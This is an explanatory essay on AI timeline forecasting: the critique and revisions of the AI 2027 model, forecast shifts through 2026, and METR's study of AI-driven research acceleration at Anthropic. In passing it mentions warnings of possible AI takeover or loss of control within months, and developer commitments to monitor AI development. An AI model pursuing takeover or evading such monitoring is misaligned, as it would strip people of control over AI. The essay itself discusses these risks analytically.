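In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique almost as long as the forecast's documentation. He had read the code as well as the text, and he mainly criticized the faster-than-exponential curve.

"Superexponential" describes any growth faster than exponential, and titotal saw no good reason to choose a curve that becomes infinite within four years. The authors had fixed the shrinkage at 10%, with no range, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. When titotal entered 2030 into the formula, it returned a complex number, because the horizon becomes infinite before then. The authors could answer that the model stops at a superhuman coder, long before infinity, but they still needed evidence for the curve's shape up to that point.

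He then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The historical data alone therefore could not justify giving this particular curve a 40–45% chance.

He also objected that the starting horizon hardly mattered. Another user had changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The shorter starting horizon adds about 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take more than 13 years, but if each doubling is faster than the last, they delay Jurkovic's target by only about 15 months. A forecast based on measured ability should depend much more on what AI can do now.

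Lifland gave a partial answer in the notes to his May update of *Timelines Forecast*. He argued that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that doubling times are already shrinking, because the arguments for shrinkage apply mostly to long tasks. That is reasonable, but the original model didn't include this adjustment.

titotal next ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, although Jurkovic had estimated that such help made algorithms improve only 3–30% faster. Once titotal included the speed-up, the middle version of the shrinking-doublings curve didn't match METR's past measurements at all. Even the version labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially.

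He also found problems with the presentation. The document showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. Its caption gave a shrinkage of 15% instead of 10%, and the original version left out METR's two earliest models.

### What the authors conceded and what they defended

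The authors apologised for the graph and paid titotal $500 under a bounty programme for finding mistakes. They also withdrew one of their arguments that progress was accelerating, which was based on companies releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, because release dates bunch together even if the models inside the companies improve at a constant rate.

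The backwards test exposed a bug. Suppose AI now makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make them improve 8.5 times as fast. Halfway to that coder, the model was supposed to give a speedup of 1.87 times, but its code gave 3.06. Correcting this moved the median forecast about nine months later.

An earlier critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted larger changes. Lifland's May update handled diminishing returns to research better, which alone delayed the time-horizon model's median by 13 months. It also replaced the fixed 10% shrinkage with a range and made shrinking doublings more likely at longer horizons. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team calculated that all the corrections together moved this model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55%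 to about 30%.

Those are large changes for a few months in which Lifland's main estimates about AI stayed the same, and they are a good reason to distrust the model's exact median. But 30% is still a high probability for such an event, so the corrections weakened the claim that 2027 was plausible less than they weakened the median.

The authors kept the faster-than-exponential curve but decided that 45% had been too low a probability for it. Lifland gives it about 90% in the model that replaced this one. Their main argument is that AI will eventually be better than the best people at tasks of every length. METR measures length by how long people take, so no task would then be long enough to bring the AI's success rate below 50%, and its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon, so growth has to become faster at some point.

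The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that METR's practice of timing only the people who succeed complicates this argument. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour and an AI succeeds 30% of the time, the AI is far more reliable than people but still falls short of a one-hour horizon on such tasks. Lifland prefers a definition that assumes people would finish every task eventually.

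He also argues that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many unrelated skills, while an AI that can complete a 100-year project already has most of the skills for a 500-year one. titotal doubted that this holds for projects of realistic length. An amateur can complete a week's work by following tutorials, but a year-long project may require years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

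Even if Lifland is right that the curve must bend upwards, neither argument shows that this will happen in the 2020s. He said the model's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and wild disagreement about how capable an automated coder has to be. To choose the shape for the later model, he estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be before looking at what those estimates implied, then gave a little weight to the fit with past data. That guards against choosing numbers to get a desired date, but the curve still depends largely on his intuition.

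### Should anyone act on such a model?

titotal thought that people should not base major decisions on a model without strong theory or a good match to past data. He recommended plans that would work across very different futures, and declined to offer a forecast of his own.

Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the question of when AGI will arrive. Law school, for example, has a high cost now and benefits spread over decades, so someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it is far away. He thought a flawed model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone. *The practical value of flawed models* took a similar position, praising titotal's technical work but finding him too confident in his philosophical conclusions.

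Other forum users doubted that a model was worth using just because it was the best available. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's, and considered them worse than having no formal model. Another said that the authors' intuitions deserved some weight because of their good record, but were a completely different kind of evidence from an extrapolated trend. This reader had never put much trust in the calculations and had changed their view only because "these authors have these intuitions". A reader who defers to the authors in this way has little reason to change their mind again over a bug in the code.

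A defender of the project thought the model was best understood as a check that the team's broader view didn't contradict known trends. This interpretation fits the order in which the team did the work. Lifland accepted that the document should perhaps have warned readers how much it relied on judgement, but worried that a warning would make people dismiss it altogether. He added a warning in December 2025.

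### How the story spread

The authors designed the release to reach far beyond the forums. The website offered audio and video versions. It also quoted a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, who cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball. Alexander announced the scenario to his blog's large readership and appeared with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said his role was to use his celebrity to get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor at an aid expert's talk on famine.

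Within weeks, the team reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the podcast interview. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. By June a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views. Partly for that reason, titotal decided to examine the forecast, which he had been happy to ignore until then. Lifland said the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

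In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the story. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The committee in the story faces the same problem, but American politicians were worried about losing an AI race to China long before April 2025, so Vance's answer is not evidence that the story changed his mind.

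Visits and views also don't measure how many people shortened their timelines. Lifland believes that many readers moved towards thinking AGI could come quickly, and that many newcomers to AI safety discovered the field through the scenario. Neither he nor his critics had a before-and-after survey of readers.

### What a story does to a forecast

The authors gave two main reasons for writing a story. One was that concrete predictions let people work out later who was right. A vague statement that AI will soon transform the world would be much harder to prove wrong, but the AI Futures Project has already graded the scenario's numbers for 2025 and found that progress was slower than predicted.

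The other reason was persuasion. Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and Alexander hoped that this one would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible. But each added detail can make a story feel more realistic while making it less likely to come true. Suppose a plot needs five developments, each with a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. A reader may find every step believable, but the whole plot has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵).

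Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely course for the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, and accepted that many details would be wrong. For example, he recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular set of goals the AI has in the story. He also thought they might have included too few strange events, since the real future will probably contain some unlikely ones.

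On LessWrong, a commenter said that the scenario had at least turned out to be "good propaganda". Another answered that people with real reasons for a belief shouldn't have to exaggerate or mislead anyone to spread it, but added that they weren't saying the authors had lied. A participant in a related thread was suspicious of gripping stories by default, because they work equally well for true and false claims. This is a fair objection to treating the scenario's popularity as evidence for its predicted date, but it applies equally to stories in which AI progress stalls.

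The title made the problem worse, since it did not reflect slower forecasts such as FutureSearch's. Lifland acknowledged that the name had led readers to focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. He had hoped for more rival scenarios that readers could compare with this one. The team offered prizes for them, and titotal entered a story called "Slopworld", which he said was not a forecast.

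## Mid-2025 to summer 2026: forecasts lengthen, then shorten again

While *AI 2027* reached its largest audience, its authors moved their forecasts later. They continued to do this until January 2026, then moved them earlier within three months. The table shows the medians that the AI Futures Project has published for Kokotajlo and Lifland. AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: AGI | Kokotajlo: automated coder | Lifland: automated coder |
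|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The AGI dates forecast in April 2026 are approximate because the project reported only that they had moved about 1.5 years earlier. Even after that change, both men expected AGI later than they had a year before.

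### Why expectations cooled

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, tried in January 2026 to explain why so many people had lengthened their timelines. He started with the reasoning models that had caused the excitement a year earlier. These models did better partly because they reasoned better, but more than two-thirds of the gain seems to have come from giving them longer to think. It was feasible to increase their thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world does not have enough chips to increase it from one minute to 100 for ordinary questions.

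Companies could instead spend more on training models to reason, but models learn inefficiently this way. A model may write hundreds of pages on a problem and be graded only on whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a model might learn a millionth as much per unit of computation this way as it did by predicting the next word. The gains also didn't carry over to other tasks as people had hoped. Models that had become much better at mathematics still could not reliably book a flight, and they didn't improve over months on the job as a new employee would.

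Wiblin was not very confident in this explanation, since AI companies had run into diminishing returns before and had found something else to scale up each time. Costs were also falling quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, and a year later it got the same result for $11. He still said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI fully automated AI research in 2027, and thought 2029 or 2030 was the earliest that seemed plausible.

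Outside the industry, the reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 probably mattered more. Wiblin described a common view among journalists and academics that GPT-5 was a massive failure and showed that progress had more or less stopped. On Epoch AI's capability index, the model was in the middle of the faster trend that began in 2024. People may still have been disappointed because its time horizon, as measured by METR, was less than double that of o3, which had come out four months earlier. It was more than 20 times as long as GPT-4's, but few users were comparing GPT-5 with a model from 2023.

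Two White House advisers drew a stronger conclusion. David Sacks wrote that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan wrote that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI. GPT-5 could not disprove that idea, because a model that arrives on trend is some evidence against a sudden leap but little evidence about whether the trend reaches AGI in 2028 or 2040.

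In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AGI was about a decade away. His opinion carried weight because he had helped build AI systems and was clearly not hostile to them. By then, people considered ten years a sceptical forecast. On Metaculus, the forecast for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later.

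### The December 2025 model

On December 31, 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the two models behind *AI 2027* with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model still extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding. It then estimates how quickly AI will gain "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and how fast AI could improve itself after that.

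With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon model, run the same way, had given January 2027 if the growth of time horizons sped up and September 2028 if it stayed exponential. The delay was therefore between three and five years. The project broke down the five-year version:

| What changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
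| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also depends on computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The largest item corrects two mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the rate of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In practice the easy improvements run out, so a company needs more and more research to keep up its pace. The old model also overestimated the contribution of AI systems only partway to a superhuman coder. About half of this second error came from the bug titotal's critique had exposed.

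Very little of the five-year change came from observing AI progress. The project attributed 0.6 years to slower growth in 80% time horizons than it had predicted, and said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The five years are also measured from the model as published in April 2025. Corrections in the following months had already made that model's median more than two years later, so the December update was a smaller change for anyone who had followed them.

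Kokotajlo accepted the model's later date despite his intuition that an automated coder could not be more than five years away. METR's trend had been steeper since 2024, but he suspected this was a temporary effect of companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. His date depended heavily on this judgement. If horizons grew at a steady exponential rate, his settings gave 2034 for an automated coder, but with the recent doubling time of about four months they gave 2030.

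He also wrote that he would shorten his timeline if horizons kept growing at the recent pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled. He added that he had some private information pointing to earlier dates, and that he expected to shorten his forecast within one to three months.

### "The world has a few more years"

The Washington Post ran that headline in January, according to the AI Futures Project's list. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his "timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several of these articles wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both later, and 2027 was only one of the most likely single years. Some newspapers also attributed the date on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's inputs.

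Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, so "a few more years" fairly described the size of the change. But the starting point was wrong, which made it look as if a firm prediction had failed before 2027 had begun.

### Coding agents and the April update

By the time the articles appeared, opinion had begun to shift back toward shorter timelines. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in November, and over the winter holidays Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went viral among programmers and people who had never programmed. A Google engineer reported that Claude Code had taken an hour to reproduce a prototype of a system her team had spent a year working out how to build. The December model did not include Opus 4.5's best result, a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, because it used only 80% horizons.

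In early February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Wiblin, who had published his account of the pessimism only weeks earlier, added a postscript saying that timelines were "suddenly very short again".

Anthropic's revenue, at least, had also passed Kokotajlo's test. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue took a year to triple.

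On 2 April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The change was partly a response to METR's new measurements of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, whose time horizons had stayed on the fast trend. Partly because of these results, the forecasters cut their estimate of the horizons' current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). They also relied on METR's revised set of tasks, which showed a faster trend than the old one. The revised tasks gave a better measurement of past progress but were not evidence that progress had sped up since December.

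After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. On a steady trend, that means 1.6 fewer doublings, which at the pace he now assumes accounts for about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half change in his forecast. But Lifland's date moved by about as much, and the update does not mention him reducing the requirement, so the faster trend was probably the main cause of both changes.

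The new abilities were uneven in much the way Wiblin had described. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The writer had expected about four times. On typical work inside AI companies, horizons were still a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

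### Who else changed their minds

That spring, FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to the April 2025 forecast, published a chart of how individuals' AGI forecasts had changed since 2023. Averages can shift just because different people are answering, so the chart included only people who had made at least two dated forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty.

| Period | Direction of most changes | Who moved |
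|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Earlier | Most people on the chart, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu |
| 2025 | Later | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier | Everyone who changed their forecast, including the chart's maker |

The pattern is striking, but the chart is rough. Its maker rounded all the forecasts to four dates, guessed some of the ranges, and counted very different milestones as AGI, including a superhuman coder and the automation of 99% of remote work. If someone forecast one milestone in 2025 and another in 2026, the chart could show a change of mind where there was none. It also leaves out people who looked at the new models and saw no reason to publish a new date.

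Wiblin thought opinion had probably overshot in both directions, and that the change of mood in early 2026 would turn out larger than the change in AI. He suggested that models might have improved steadily until they were good enough to use at work, causing a burst of adoption that felt like acceleration. If so, the revenue figures are good evidence that AI had become useful, but weaker evidence that it was improving faster.

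### How *AI 2027* was doing

The AI Futures Project also checked its dates by comparing events with its own scenario. In February 2026, it found that the quantities it had predicted for 2025 were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, an automated coder would arrive in 2028.

The 65% figure combines results that varied widely. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, while "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17%. The 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are further from what AI does in practice. The miss on uplift is the most serious because the forecast depends on AI accelerating its own development.

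AI 2027 set uplift in early 2025 too high, its authors said, because it was published before METR's trial found developers working more slowly with AI. By late 2025, they thought, uplift had reached roughly the level originally assumed for the start of the year. This explains the low grade, but it also means the scenario started with a speed-up that AI was not yet providing. Revenue later overtook the scenario's figure.

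In August the project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90%. It had dropped some old predictions and begun scoring public and internal uplift separately, so not all of the rise from 65% came from faster progress. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted, and public concern about AI had grown far less than predicted, at least in the survey the project had chosen. A reader objected that public concern should not count towards the pace because it doesn't make AI improve faster. Kokotajlo's team conceded that leaving it out would have given earlier dates.

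### August: three methods, one date

The AI Futures Project was by then uneasy about relying so much on METR's graph, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. Its August update added two other methods. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors preferred, extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If U is the uplift now, and U − 1 doubles every d months, the wait for an automated coder is:

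d × log₂((uplift at automated coder − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The weakest part of the forecast is its estimate of the current uplift. METR's repeat of its developer trial gave 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as something like a lower bound. Starting from that figure, the same formula gives spring 2030. His doubling time came partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling every two months. But the two figures are not quite comparable, because the first was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5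 months because Mythos was above the long-run trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods were not independent, because the same people chose the inputs and the methods share the full model's assumptions about computing power and research. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift figures.

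The update also clarified that, from August, the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some authors had already been assuming this, but the project's documentation had implied the opposite. Readers who wanted to know when AI would actually arrive now had to account for possible government delays themselves.

The forecasts shortened slightly in August and changed much more in November. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was now less than two and a half years away, yet he and Lifland were no closer to agreeing. Lifland accepted that this was somewhat concerning. Another reader asked whether OpenAI's forthcoming Astra had affected the forecast, and was told that it had not, because the release of a more powerful system every few months was already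 built into the model.

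## Autumn 2026: one report moves many forecasts to 2027

In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November, they and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was a study of Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier. People at the leading companies had already been making similar claims.

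### What the companies said first

Anthropic was cautious at first. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code being added to its products. Anthropic thought AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate, so they no longer registered improvements.

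In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had used its own models to rate the work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on METR's study, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

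Many curves fit the February and August figures. A straight line through them rises by about four percentage points a month, passing 50% in early 2027 and reaching 100% a year later. If the share had kept growing by the same factor each month, Claude would have been leading everything by about November 2026.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases,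 and that he expected more acceleration over the next year. The personal blogger therandomarchivist collected both remarks in a piece titled *2027*.

Pichai was speaking to shareholders, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so both companies had reasons to make their progress sound fast. METR's study gave outsiders a measurement from an organisation that was not selling AI.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

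METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some particularly sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for.

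The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Until October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), which reproduced METR's graph. That is about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

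That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The index depends on estimates of how hard each test is, and when METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

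The result depends partly on models the public has never used. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi acknowledged that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

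METR then tried to work out why progress had sped up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez wrote in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a summary for 80,000 Hours, that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

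The 80% applies only to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. Of the 29 points a year, 15 are the old rate and 14 are the acceleration. AI accounts for about 11 of those 14 points, which would raise the old rate to about 26, or 1.7 times what it was. The AI Futures Project used this 1.7 figure in its November forecast.

People still directed the research. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting staff, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because making employees faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

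METR found no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms would halt progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. It also warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement, since it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR added that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make even an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

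Anthropic had committed to making its AI harder to steal, and to monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time AI doubled the company's rate of progress. In August it said it had not reached that point. METR reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On METR's central estimates, whether it has depends on whether causes of acceleration other than AI count. Anthropic is gaining about 29 points a year in total, close to twice the old rate. Without the 11 points that AI adds, it would still be gaining about 18 a year, and 29 is only about 1.6 times that.

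### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The public version omits much of the support for METR's explanation, including the evidence that computing power was not the cause, most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, and the analysis of bottlenecks.

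Seeing the evidence might not have settled the matter. In its report's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal, given how important the questions were.

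Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. MIRI gave a similar safety reason for its secrecy policy in 2018, but Anthropic also had a commercial one. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Zvi wanted Congress to see the full report and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

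METR's independence matters more when readers cannot check its evidence. Besides the job offer that one co-author declined, METR has continuing ties to the AI companies. They give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, and it will need their cooperation for future studies.

However, METR has criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its case on automated research. METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it completely. The November finding also contradicted Anthropic's public position, but it did not necessarily conflict with the company's financial interests, since investors may welcome news that a company's products are improving twice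 as fast.

### Who moved, and by how much

The AI Futures Project published its revision quickly because it considered the subject urgent. Lifland and colleagues warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Lifland brought his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward by about three years, and Kokotajlo brought his forward by at least one. Other evidence had also influenced them. They called for a deliberate slowdown, which their forecast does not include.

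They changed their forecasts so much partly because they had expected progress to slow down, if anything. According to Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration they now saw. An invented example shows how much such a surprise can change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a fast future, in which an acceleration like this has a 30% chance of appearing by now. They give the other 90% to slower futures, in which its chance is about 1%. The acceleration's overall chance is then about 4%, and if it appears, the probability of the fast future rises from 10% to about 75%.

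The forecaster should move that far only if they are sure the acceleration is real. If they think there is an even chance that METR has misread the evidence, they should end up at about 43%, halfway between 10% and 75%. So two people can agree on what the report would imply if true and still arrive at very different timelines because one trusts METR more.

Paul Christiano, who had once expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, gave three lectures on the situation and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi presents the lectures as a reaction to METR's report, but the report's effect on Christiano is harder to tell than its effect on Lifland, who gave his median forecasts from before and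 after it.

Lifland also said he felt "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. His statement and Christiano's warning are both about a possible loss of control and give no probability, so neither is a median date for AGI. It is also unclear what losing control would mean. An OpenAI employee known as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean that people would gradually lose influence.

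Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He thought most of the revisions were in the right direction, but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

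The forecasts also spread in less careful forms. Xinzhiyuan's summary of its article said the predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved five months earlier, confusing the lead over *AI 2027* with the change in the forecast. Patrick Wood, who wrote an introduction to METR's summary, shortened his estimate of the doubling time for AI's abilities from 3.1 months to 3.0. He also pointed out that the report uses the word "acceleration" 153 times, which is not evidence of how fast AI is improving.

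The blogger Therandomarchivist asked OpenAI's Astra to calculate when AI might begin building smarter versions of itself, then had Claude check the answer. The resulting forecast was later than the blogger's own forecast of 2027. The blogger kept to 2027 and listed signs that the race to superintelligence was nearing its end, including that several leading forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher that year.

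### Should the report have surprised anyone?

Zvi changed his views only slightly after reading METR's report and was surprised that others changed theirs so much. People inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was fast and timelines were short, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find when it looked at the same information. He thought the people making big revisions were probably right, but should have made them months earlier.

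Some of the evidence had indeed been public. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who had worked on its time-horizon study, examined Anthropic's claim that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research involves much more than coding, so this did not mean eight times as much research. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and only Claude had checked his mathematics.

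Others expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Source | What it estimates | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, before the report | AI research in 2026 | 1.15–1.3 times |
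| Kwa, July | One researcher's output, from coding agents alone | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Research with AI compared with research without it | Less than 2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 documentation, September | Speed-up at Anthropic | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 documentation | Model improvement compared with the earlier rate | 1.7 times |
| METR, November | Growth in the AECI compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
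| Anthropic staff polls, October | Each employee's own productivity | About 12 times |

Even if Kwa's estimate is correct, the company's research may have sped up much less, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Anyone who had followed Anthropic's documentation already knew of a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times, so the increase to 1.9 was a weak reason to move a forecast by three years.

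But Zvi's objection is less convincing for people who had discounted what the companies said. Employees can sincerely overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR had found when it timed developers in 2025, and companies can profit from sounding close to AGI. An outside organisation had now seen the data, agreed that progress was much faster and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. That was new evidence, and it was reasonable to wait for it. Anthropic's public statements had also been mixed. As recently as August, it had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

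### Slower progress on real work

Some evidence from other companies suggests a later date. Naam examined what OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's graph would predict.

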